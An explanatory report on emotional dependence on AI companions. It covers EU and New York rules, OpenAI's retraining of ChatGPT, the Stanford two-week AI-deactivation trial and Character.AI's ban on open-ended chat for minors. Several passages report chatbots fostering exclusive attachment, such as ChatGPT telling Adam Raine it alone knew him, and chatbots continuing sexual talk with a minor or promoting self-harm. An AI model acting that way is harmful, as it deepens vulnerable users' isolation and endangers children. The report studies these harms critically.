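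Article 14 covers both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Companies would have to avoid features and behavior that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). They would have to assess the risks before release, and all but small firms would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or display it prominently to minors.

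The duties could also affect adults, because they apply unless a company has established that the user is over 18, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). If Desmond lived in France and his companion app had not established his age, the app would have to treat him as a minor. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce these rules.

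Unlike New York's notice requirement, the EU proposal would require a company to change the companion itself. This could address the causes of dependence more directly, but it would be much harder to enforce, because judging whether a design is likely to create dependence is harder than checking whether a notice appears every three hours. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. None of these remarks seems harmful alone, but over months they could lead the child to rely on the companion at the expense of other people.

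In Roeingh's reading, the proposed EU rules would not ban emotional engagement or companionship, so a company could still offer a lonely teenager a comforting chatbot. The company would have to predict when comfort was likely to turn into dependence, and that point might differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old. The proposal is narrower than the description given by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports her saying that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

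Roeingh adds that a chatbot can seem like a friend without calling itself one, because its replies are consistently warm and agreeable. This behavior can come from how companies train their models, and Article 14 does not expressly mention training. A company could therefore remove every heart and pet name from its app and still have a chatbot that encourages attachment.

Companies could test for the risk by adapting the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, which compared friendlier and less friendly models over four weeks. But the participants were adults, and it would be hard to justify deliberately giving children a version that might make them dependent. They might have to test on adults and then monitor young users closely after release.

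### Memory as a cause of attachment and a safeguard

New York's law defines an AI companion partly by its memory of earlier conversations, so a chatbot that kept nothing from them would apparently fall outside the law. Article 14 of the EU proposal would prohibit chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. According to Roeingh, the Commission's reasons are that persistent memory collects sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time.

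A chatbot's memory gives the user a shared history with it and can also bring the user back. For example, if a 14-year-old quarrels with her mother on Tuesday and her AI companion asks on Wednesday whether they have made up, she has a reason to return on Thursday with the answer.

However, the restriction may have a modest effect if, as Akbulut and colleagues found, repeated contact matters more for closeness than personal information does. A companion with limited memory could still become important to Noor if it were always available.

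Memory can also help a chatbot detect danger. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening. If the chatbot has no memory of the conversation the next day, it may miss the significance of what the child says then. The safety exception is meant for such cases.

That exception is easy to apply to a single alarming message, but some dangers only become visible when several ordinary remarks are put together. If Noor says on Monday that she skipped lunch, on Wednesday that she felt dizzy in gym class and on Friday that she is pleased her jeans are loose, no single remark would necessarily raise concern. A system would need to have kept the first two to recognize the third as a warning. But if a company may use every remark that could later matter for safety, the exception could cover most of what a teenager says.

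A company could partly avoid this problem by having a safety system search earlier conversations for signs of danger and letting the companion draw on them only when the system found some. Noor's companion would then respond to a possible eating disorder but wouldn't ask about her mother. The company would still store her private remarks, so this would do more to limit attachment than to protect her privacy.

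### Parental controls and narrower safeguards

Some critics think governments should regulate less of people's relationships with chatbots and give parents more control. Ambrose (2026) argues this in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Ambrose opposes government time limits, age checks for every user, relying on warning labels and describing heavy use as "addiction". There were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, and Ambrose warns that companies may face conflicting state rules that don't protect children.

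Ambrose would have parents mark a child's account when setting up a phone or computer. Apps with age-restricted content would then have to check for the mark, and adults would not have to prove their age to each one. Parents could also choose privacy settings and time limits to suit their own child, so one family might allow a shy teenager an hour with a companion each evening and another might allow none. Ambrose also supports some direct duties, including safeguards for conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts.

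However, parents may not know what chatbot use there is to control. In June 2026 the polling company YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Galissaire's *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (2026) reports that 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general chatbots or similar tools at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Among children of that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with the technology.

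The survey also gives some reason to take time spent seriously. Of the teenagers who used AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. Galissaire warns that these answers are not evidence of addiction, and Ambrose is also cautious about the word. But a teenager who wants to cut down might welcome a limit whether or not they are addicted.

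Galissaire concludes that the companies designing chatbots should bear the main responsibility, and also criticizes the KIDS Act on this point. The proposal would bar most children under 13 from having their own social media accounts but let them use AI companions if a parent enables access through parental controls. Galissaire accepts that the difference may be justified but wants evidence for it.

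Requiring a parent to enable access is nonetheless stronger than offering optional controls. A father who doesn't know that his daughter confides in a chatbot won't think to restrict it, but he would find out if she needed him to turn it on. This works only if the company can tell that she is a child. Ambrose's optional mark would reveal her age only if her father had set it. The EU's approach would require companies to assess all users' ages, including adults who would rather not provide evidence of their age.

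## Turning users toward other people: ChatGPT's replies and a trial without AI

The proposed EU rules would require companies to change how chatbots behave toward minors. OpenAI had already made such a change for users of all ages in October 2025, when it retrained ChatGPT to respond to signs of emotional dependence by encouraging users to spend time with other people. This approach can fail if ChatGPT doesn't give the intended reply, or if the user reads the reply and carries on as before. OpenAI has published figures on the replies, but the evidence about the effect on users' lives is indirect and comes mostly from experiments that took AI away from people or assigned them to use it.

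### The intended reply

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's answers. OpenAI's guidelines on "emotional reliance" distinguish healthy use, such as Desmond's, from an exclusive attachment, such as Ruth's, that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

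In OpenAI's example of a reply to someone who prefers talking to AI, ChatGPT says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It says real people can surprise and challenge the user and show care in ways that go beyond words on a screen, then asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

The closing question is useful because someone who finds people judgmental needs different advice from someone whose friends are asleep at three in the morning. But the question also invites another message, and in the same reply ChatGPT assures the user that it is available at any time, which is one reason people come to depend on it.

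The example is also an easy case, because the user states the preference outright. Ruth never does, so ChatGPT would need information from earlier evenings to notice that she asks for reassurance after every quarrel.

Some of the replies OpenAI wants to prevent are much worse than failing to suggest that a user call a friend. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites Senate testimony by the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In messages quoted there, the chatbot told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, while the chatbot had seen everything and was still his friend.

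### How OpenAI measured the problem and the improvement

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, and it found such signs in 0.03% of messages. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share of users showing these signs has stayed the same, that would be about 1.5 million people.

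That number is rough, because rare conversations are hard to count. OpenAI warns that even an accurate test for something rare may flag more people wrongly than rightly. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are attached in this way, and that a detector correctly flags 900 of them but also wrongly flags 999 others, or one in every thousand of the remaining users. A company that counted the flags would report a share of 0.19% when the true share was 0.10%. If ChatGPT made similar errors when choosing its replies, more than half of the users it nudged toward other people would not have needed the nudge.

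OpenAI reported that, in live conversations, ChatGPT replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance were about 80% less common than with the August version of GPT-5. It did not publish the starting rate, so outsiders can't tell how many such replies remain.

The company also tested both versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, using AI models to grade the replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 50.7% of replies were acceptable before the update and 97.6% after it. Neither figure describes ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who rated 507 replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o, an older model.

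The clinicians' figure has a different baseline, so it doesn't contradict the others. But the 97.6% score mainly shows how closely ChatGPT follows OpenAI's own idea of a good reply, because OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to track the results. Even clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI also promised to include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models. It publishes the results of these tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the main table of difficult conversations has no entry for emotional reliance. In OpenAI's tests of its new GPT-Live voice models, the larger one scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, worse than the existing voice mode's 0.88, even though OpenAI had built the test around the existing mode's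 failures.

Results for teenagers were better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18, although the largest gains were in other areas, such as eating disorders. OpenAI trained Astra not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships. With users of any age, the model is not supposed to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships.

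All these scores measure the quality of replies, and a good reply may change nothing in the user's life. Ruth could read a kind, sensible suggestion to call a friend and still call nobody. She could also resent the suggestion, as some GPT-4o users resented OpenAI redirecting their chats to another model. If attached users left for a companion app because they disliked the new replies, OpenAI would see fewer signs of attachment in ChatGPT, but those users might be as dependent as before.

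### Two weeks without AI

An experiment led by Stanford University researchers did measure changes in users' lives, but it removed AI instead of changing its replies. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to do so for one day.

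The one-day break was a fairer comparison than no break. Everyone had agreed to give up AI, so the groups were less likely to differ in what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. The researchers also meant it to prevent a large difference in dropout between the groups, but it only partly did.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from a phone. Participants earned $22.25 for completing the surveys, plus a bonus if they stayed off AI, which was $80 for the two-week group and $5.71 for the one-day group.

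Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.) The two-week group also reported more frequent in-person contact, by 0.18 standard deviations, and more social support, by 0.10. Time spent socializing rose by 0.13 more in the two-week group, but chance could explain that average difference. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists it among the significant results. The gap did widen significantly over the two weeks.

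Neither mood nor broader psychological well-being changed significantly. Zhao and colleagues point out that other studies of similar length, including the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, have also found little change in well-being. Giving up AI did not significantly change the hours people worked either, so they apparently did not make time for the extra contact by working less.

The participants' accounts suggest that a ban on a work tool could make someone less lonely by prompting small conversations. Some people asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. But only 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people in this way, while 18.8% described seeking out more interaction in general and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. About as many answers reported little or no change in social life (42.3%)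 as an improvement (41.5%).

Zhao and colleagues also tested this explanation statistically. People who socialized more, or enjoyed it more, one week into the experiment tended to be less lonely at the end, which could account for part of the effect. But the researchers randomly assigned only the break from AI, so something else, such as a friend's visit, could have made a participant both more sociable and less lonely.

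People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but the amount of time they spent on ChatGPT each day made no detectable difference. This fits poorly with the idea that heavy daily use is the main problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so removing it changes more for long-time users. Early adopters may also differ from other people in ways the study did not measure.

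### How small the effect is

One way to picture a difference of 0.10 standard deviations is to draw one person at random from each group and ask how often the one who gave up AI for two weeks would be less lonely. If giving up AI had no effect, the answer would be 50%.

Suppose that loneliness scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the averages are 0.10 apart. The difference between two randomly drawn people then averages 0.10, but it varies with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because both people's scores vary. Dividing 0.10 by 1.41 gives 0.07, and 52.8% of a bell curve lies on the favorable side of that point:

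P(the person from the two-week group is less lonely) = Φ(0.10 / √2) ≈ 0.53

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In about 53 of 100 such pairs, the person who gave up AI would be the less lonely one.

Two weeks after the experiment, when participants were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, which raises the 53% to about 55%. Judging from the reported p-values, the true effect plausibly lay between about 0.01 and 0.19 during the experiment and between about 0.03 and 0.30 at the follow-up. These ranges overlap heavily, so the larger difference doesn't show that the benefit grew. The researchers also chose a sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3. When a study detects a much smaller effect than it was designed for, the estimate is more likely than usual to be too high.

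A small average effect can still matter. The effect may be close to zero for most people and large for a few, and small benefits add up across a billion users. But a suggestion to call a friend will probably change users less than fourteen days without AI, because they can ignore the suggestion and keep using the chatbot.

### Who took part and who dropped out

Most participants were not emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

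The entry rules also kept out some of the people who matter most to this report. The study required fifteen minutes of chatbot use every day, so Ruth, who uses hers for fifteen minutes three or four nights a week, would not have qualified. Neither would Desmond, because he talks to Replika and the study was for people whose main AI assistant was ChatGPT. Participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone who can't imagine an evening without a companion might refuse. Ilse, the translator who keeps ChatGPT open all day, is closer to the typical participant.

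The effect on a dependent person could be larger or smaller than the average. Two weeks without reassurance from a chatbot might send Ruth back to her friends. But they have drifted away, so it might instead leave her alone with her quarrels. We can't tell from the experiment which is more likely.

Dropout makes the results less certain. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the two-week group completed the survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, probably in part because the two-week group had $80 to collect. By the follow-up, 442 of the original 625 people remained, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly those with busy social lives, the remaining members would look lonelier and the benefit of giving up AI would look too large. If they were mostly the loneliest, the benefit would look too small. Zhao and colleagues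 corrected for dropout at the end of the two weeks and got similar results.

Of those who finished the two-week break from AI, 19% had used it during that time. The main comparison still counts them in the break group, so it may slightly understate the effect of staying off AI completely.

The social outcomes are also self-reported, and participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks. Those in the two-week group may have wanted the effort to have been worthwhile, which could have biased their answers. Participants' reports of their AI use give some reason for caution. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. The records cover fewer people and only one chatbot, so the reports may still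 be right.

### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Other researchers have assigned people to use a chatbot and measured the effects. They compared the chatbot with very different alternatives, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

A chatbot can relieve loneliness when the alternative is a solitary pastime. De Freitas describes experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion than after watching YouTube or writing a journal. Talking to the companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. It helped mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, the benefit came back each day but did not build up. In a six-week study, college students who received a wellness-oriented companion app became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing.

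De Freitas also cites a trial by Li, Folk and colleagues in which loneliness fell more among people who texted every day with another person, chosen for them at random, than among those who texted with an AI companion. The comparison was not quite even, because the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Still, the peers were strangers at the start, and few lonely people are assigned someone friendly to text. The trial is therefore better evidence for programs that introduce people to each other than for telling someone with no one to call that they should call a friend.

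In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing text-based word games. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. But with only about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, four times the effect on loneliness in the Stanford experiment.

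In the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. This impact could be good or bad, because the measure counted how far an answer was from neutral in either direction. The researchers did not assign anyone to see Replika as humanlike, and people inclined to see it that way may also be inclined to report strong effects of all kinds.

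The largest of these trials, a 2025 experiment by Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, compared topics of conversation. The researchers had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned personal topics to some, non-personal topics to others, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. Shi and colleagues, some of whom worked on the trial, report that among participants with personal topics, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% and the preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those with a free choice of topic, the preference for a human fell by 5.4% and the preference for an AI rose by 9.5%. Both changes were negligible among those with non-personal topics.

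Stated preferences may not match behavior, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Someone can become more open to confiding in a chatbot and still call family as often as before. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can show that personal chats shifted preferences more than non-personal ones did, but not how people would have fared without a chatbot. Participants used GPT-4o before OpenAI's October 2025 update, so the trial doesn't show whether replies that mention friends and family would have prevented the shift.

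This result does not necessarily contradict the Stanford experiment, in which people who used AI mainly for work became less lonely without it, because the two trials measured different things. Asking ChatGPT for a recipe may not change whom a person would confide in, but it can replace a phone call to a parent.

A much longer study by Folk and Dunn, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, followed people for 12 months to examine whether turning to AI for companionship predicts later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. De Freitas counts it among the strongest work supporting the concern that AI companions displace human company or weaken social skills. Its weakness is that participants chose how much to use AI. Following them over time helps establish which came first, but a divorce in March could lead someone both to start using a companion app in April and to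 feel lonelier in June.

The table separates the findings that rest on random assignment from those that are only correlations.

| Study | What the researchers assigned at random | What that comparison showed | What is only a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Fourteen days or one day without AI | Slightly less loneliness and more contact in person after fourteen days | Greater benefit for people with older ChatGPT accounts |
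| OpenAI–MIT trial | Topic of a daily chat | Personal chats shifted stated preferences from humans toward AI | People who used the chatbot longer were lonelier |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | No significant overall effect on social life | People who saw Replika as humanlike reported more impact on their relationships |
| Li and colleagues | A human peer or a chatbot to text | Loneliness fell more with the peer | None reported here |
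| Folk and Dunn | Nothing | Not applicable | How companionship use and loneliness predict each other over 12 months |

The OpenAI–MIT trial randomly assigned conversation topics, but participants decided how long to keep talking after the required five minutes. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that talking longer made people lonelier, since lonely people may have chosen to talk longer.

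### When to redirect, and whether it works

Shi and colleagues draw a lesson about timing from the trial. They argue that many people start getting emotional support from AI by accident, while using it for something else. For example, a worker who asks for help with a tense email might complain about the recipient and find the chatbot's sympathetic reply surprisingly good. The next time something goes wrong at work, the chatbot is an obvious place to turn. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones easier.

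If Shi and colleagues are right, OpenAI's training may start too late. It focuses on conversations with signs of exclusive attachment, which OpenAI finds in a fraction of a percent of users. In the trial, preferences shifted among people asked to chat for only five minutes a day, few of whom would have shown such signs. Shi and colleagues therefore want chatbots to tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support, and to prompt them occasionally to share the same worry with a friend, relative or professional. They would also limit how much a chatbot remembers from earlier emotional conversations.

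Earlier redirection would reach far more people who don't need it. Shi and colleagues cite reports that about 3% of interactions with general chatbots involve emotional support, a hundred times the share of messages in which OpenAI sees signs of heightened attachment. Most of those users are probably like the worker with the email, who may already have complained to a friend at lunch. A suggestion to talk to someone would be harmless once but tiresome if repeated, and it could be painful for a person who has nobody to talk to.

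The right suggestion may also depend on what draws a person to the chatbot. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, a University of British Columbia study of Reddit posts, separates people absorbed in role-play stories, people attached to a simulated companion and people who can't stop asking questions. The strategies that users said had helped them cut down differed between the three types. This makes sense, because calling a friend could replace some of what a companion provides but would do little for someone who stays up late asking factual questions. However, the posts can't establish whether any strategy works, because people who recovered may credit whatever they tried last, and those who tried the same thing and failed may never have posted.

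None of these studies tested whether redirecting users toward other people helps them. OpenAI graded replies without reporting what users did next, Zhao and colleagues took the chatbot away, and Shi and colleagues proposed prompts without testing them. A direct test would give some users a chatbot that redirects them and others one that doesn't, then compare their loneliness and contact with other people over several months. A simple comparison would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.10 standard deviations. Those groups would be a tiny share of the users OpenAI believes may be heavily attached.

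OpenAI might reasonably refuse to withhold supportive replies from people in distress, but it could compare two ways of directing them toward other people. One version of ChatGPT might remind Ruth that she deserves connection with others, as in OpenAI's example, while the other might ask which friend she misses most and help her write a first message.

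## Character.AI's time limit and ban on open-ended chat for minors

Redirection leaves users free to keep chatting, but in November 2025 the companion app Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat with its characters. For the four weeks before the ban, it limited them to two hours of chat a day or less.

### From an hourly notice to a ban

In October 2024, the family of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued Character.AI. He had taken his own life after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Character.AI expressed its condolences on X and linked to a list of new safety measures, including better detection of talk about self-harm, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The company also introduced a notice telling users when they had spent an hour on the platform.

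A second lawsuit accused the company of exposing a 9-year-old to "hypersexualized content" and promoting self-harm to a 17-year-old. That December, as *Amid lawsuits and criticism, Character AI unveils new safety tools for teens* reports, the company announced a separate model for teenagers, blocks on sensitive topics and more prominent notices that its chatbots are not human. It also gave minors less freedom than adults to change the hourly notice. Teenagers could still chat all night, and more families sued over the following year.

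On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they would have a daily limit, which would start at two hours and "ramp down in the coming weeks", according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) puts minors at about 10% of the app's 20 million users. That figure may be too low. Harrison Dupré notes in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats* that minors are thought to be a very large share of users, and that the company has consistently refused to give journalists data on users' ages.

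The company said regulators had asked about the content teenagers might see and about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". Better filters would not resolve the second concern, because a long, friendly conversation could cause harm without containing anything objectionable. The ban went far beyond California's new law, which requires reminders and other safeguards for minors but lets them keep chatting.

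The company began switching off chat on 24 November, first in the United States, and finished the next day.

### How the company checked ages

Character.AI had relied on users to enter their own date of birth. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, notes that they could easily enter a false one. For the ban, the company built a model that estimates a user's age from the kinds of characters they talk to and other information, such as the email account they signed up with. Adults whom the model wrongly classifies as minors can appeal through Persona, an outside verification company. According to PiunikaWeb, Persona first asks for a selfie and, if that is inconclusive, for a government ID.

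Such a model misses some minors and flags some adults. Suppose the app has 2 million minors and 18 million adults, and the model catches 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 1.8 million minors and 900,000 adults, so a third of the people asked to prove their age would be adults. It would miss the other 200,000 minors, who would keep chatting.

Many adults did not want to prove their age. Several wrote on the app's Reddit forum that they would never upload an ID, and some cited recent data leaks at other companies. One 20-year-old, for whom the app was replaceable, wrote, "I guess that's the end of C.AI". An adult who is attached to a companion but refuses to show an ID loses it as completely as a teenager does.

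### What teenagers got instead

The company launched Stories on the day the ban took full effect (Çelebi, 2025, *Interactive fiction replaces chatbots for minors on Character.AI*). A user picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, and the story unfolds in illustrated scenes, stopping at fixed points to offer three choices. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* found the format restrictive and compared it to childhood adventure books. Teenagers also kept the app's video and image tools and could still read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

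Stories keeps the characters, but they can no longer respond to what a teenager says about her own life. If Noor wants to talk about the quarrel with her mother, none of the three choices will fit. This makes Stories much less likely to create dependence, but also a poor substitute for users who came for comfort.

Many of the most attached teenagers may be among those users. A Drexel University study examined posts by teenagers worried about their reliance on the app. About a quarter of the posts mentioned emotional or psychological support, while just over 5% mentioned creative activities or entertainment.

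### What dependent teenagers wrote about stopping

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) is based on 318 posts by 291 people on Character.AI's Reddit forum. The researchers searched for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 that contained words such as "addict", "attach", "craving" and "quit", and had 5,535 after removing duplicates and deleted posts. A language model selected 497 that appeared to be by teenagers aged 13 to 17, and the researchers checked these by hand to arrive at the final 318.

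They compared the posts with six signs that psychologists use to describe behavioral addictions such as gambling, and found all six. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* explains them in plain terms:

| Sign | What it looked like in the posts |
|---|---|
| Salience | A deepening attachment to the bots in place of people |
| Mood modification | Turning to the bots for relief from stress or loneliness |
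| Tolerance | Needing more and more chat to feel satisfied |
| Withdrawal | Feeling sad, anxious or incomplete without the bots |
| Conflict | Wanting to continue while feeling bad about how much they chatted |
| Relapse | Trying to stop, then returning days or weeks later |

The researchers found these signs across the whole collection, which is weaker evidence than finding all six in one teenager. Mood modification, for example, includes ordinary behavior such as chatting or playing a favorite record to feel better after a bad day.

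The accounts of stopping are more informative. Some teenagers quit after they noticed how the app was affecting their sleep, grades or friendships. Others gradually stopped as their offline lives became busier again. A third group left because the platform's restrictions frustrated them, which suggests that making a companion less appealing can help some users leave. But these posts predate the ban by at least seven months, and teenagers who left because a filter annoyed them may have looked for an app without one.

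In September 2026, a larger study from the same laboratory, described earlier for its findings on guilt and grief, drew 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts on many forums. Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to identify teenagers' posts. In a test, about 95% of the posts it attributed to teenagers were theirs, but it missed about a quarter of the posts teenagers had written. One user had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. Another did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it because they were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke, a harm that grades would not show.

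Neither study can show how common dependence is. The first searched for the vocabulary of addiction, so it was bound to find people who felt addicted, and the 291 people whose posts it studied are a tiny fraction of the app's teenage users. People who quit without trouble have little reason to post about it. The posts also can't establish whether using the chatbot caused teenagers' loneliness or resulted from it. They are much better evidence of what dependence feels like and what makes it hard to stop.

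### How teenagers reacted to the ban

Many young users were distraught. A 13-year-old quoted in WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* said, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots," although minors could still read their old conversations. Another teenager cried for days. On Reddit, some blamed the developers or worried parents, and one blamed other teenagers for not using the chatbots normally.

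Some minors welcomed the ban, including a few who had failed to quit. One called the app a drug and wrote, "Having it taken away is for the better." Others had mixed feelings. Harrison Dupré quotes a severely depressed teenager who reported spending 13 hours a day on Character.AI. The teenager was trying to stop and thought the app had stunted their social skills, but also felt it was keeping them alive.

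Some users in the 2026 study accepted the need for protection but objected to its breadth. They wanted companies to block sexual content and set sensible limits without taking away comfort and creative play. One said that an app had helped them manage their mental health but that, as a minor, they could no longer use it. Another stopped using a platform when it asked to verify their face.

It is harder to tell how many teenagers stopped using chatbots after the ban. A minor could get past the age check by borrowing an adult's account or being classified as an adult by the model. Switching to another chatbot was even easier, because the ban covered only one app and, as the French survey found, even many 11- and 12-year-olds use general chatbots.

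Some users in the 2026 study worked hard to keep a companion, though not necessarily because of the ban. One copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another couldn't bear to wait out an outage and built a replacement for the platform with an AI coding tool. A third thought that a character recreated on another service would not feel like the same companion. If many teenagers feel that way, some will not switch services, but they may also grieve more.

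Researchers could estimate the ban's effect by comparing users who turned 18 shortly before 25 November 2025 with users who turned 18 a few months later. The two groups would be alike in most ways, except that the younger one lost access to open-ended chat until they turned 18. Researchers would have to measure the groups' use of all chatbots, along with their sleep, loneliness and time with friends. They would learn little about the ban's effect on 13-year-olds from this comparison.

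### A hard limit or a gradual withdrawal

The best argument for a hard limit is that some teenagers have tried to stop chatting and couldn't. A break prompt relies on the self-control they lack, and a limit they can lift relies on it again every evening. With a ban, they only need to avoid seeking out a replacement. A ban also covers teenagers who don't think they have a problem.

Safety is another argument for the ban. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, considers social companions an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. It grants that Character.AI may help with loneliness but considers the evidence weak, and it fears attachments that interfere with human relationships. Filters may not be enough, since one user in the 2026 study told a chatbot they were underage and it continued to use sexual language. Campaigners quoted in the BBC's *Character.ai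 to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* welcomed the ban but said children should never have had the feature.

The main argument against ending the chats suddenly is that it could hurt the most dependent users most. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, warned that some young people might harm themselves or attempt suicide when the chats stopped, and asked California to issue a public service announcement. A company spokesperson replied in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that Character.AI had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, announced the change widely, reduced chat hours in advance and offered lists of other forums and mental health resources. Halpern was predicting how a particular group would react, but her concern is reasonable because researchers have measured distress after many other disruptions to AI companions.

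The Drexel researchers also favor a gentler exit, with usage tracking, personalized limits and ways to leave "without a sense of abruptness or finality". Their advice concerned users who decide for themselves when and how to leave, which a ban prevents.

Character.AI shrank its daily limit over four weeks to withdraw minors gradually, but a single daily limit is gradual only for people whose normal use is slightly above it. The teenager who chatted for 13 hours a day would have dropped to two hours on the first day. A teenager who chatted for twenty minutes after school would have noticed no change until the limit fell below twenty minutes, and could then have gone from their usual routine to nothing within days.

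A limit based on each teenager's own habits would work better. Cutting the 13-hour user's allowance by a quarter every week would have taken twelve weeks to bring it below half an hour. That is a long time to leave a depressed teenager with a product the company considers unsuitable for minors, and whether it is too long depends on what the danger is. Every extra week is a risk if the chatbot might encourage self-harm or turn sexual. But if the danger is mainly that the teenager relies on the chatbot and has little else, the extra weeks could be used to find a counselor or involve a parent.

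The company could have closed open-ended chat to new minors on the day of the announcement, since they had no companion to lose, and given those already using it more time, with help from a person for the heaviest users. The case for eventually ending open-ended chat for minors is stronger than the case for ending it for all of them on the same date.

### Bankruptcy and sale

On 12 October 2026, less than eleven months after the ban, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that cites high costs, potential liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators.

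Character.AI was already losing money in 2024, when minors could still chat freely, and its accounts don't support the conclusion that protecting minors bankrupted it. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. In 2024 it spent $13.8 million a month on computing power. Its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

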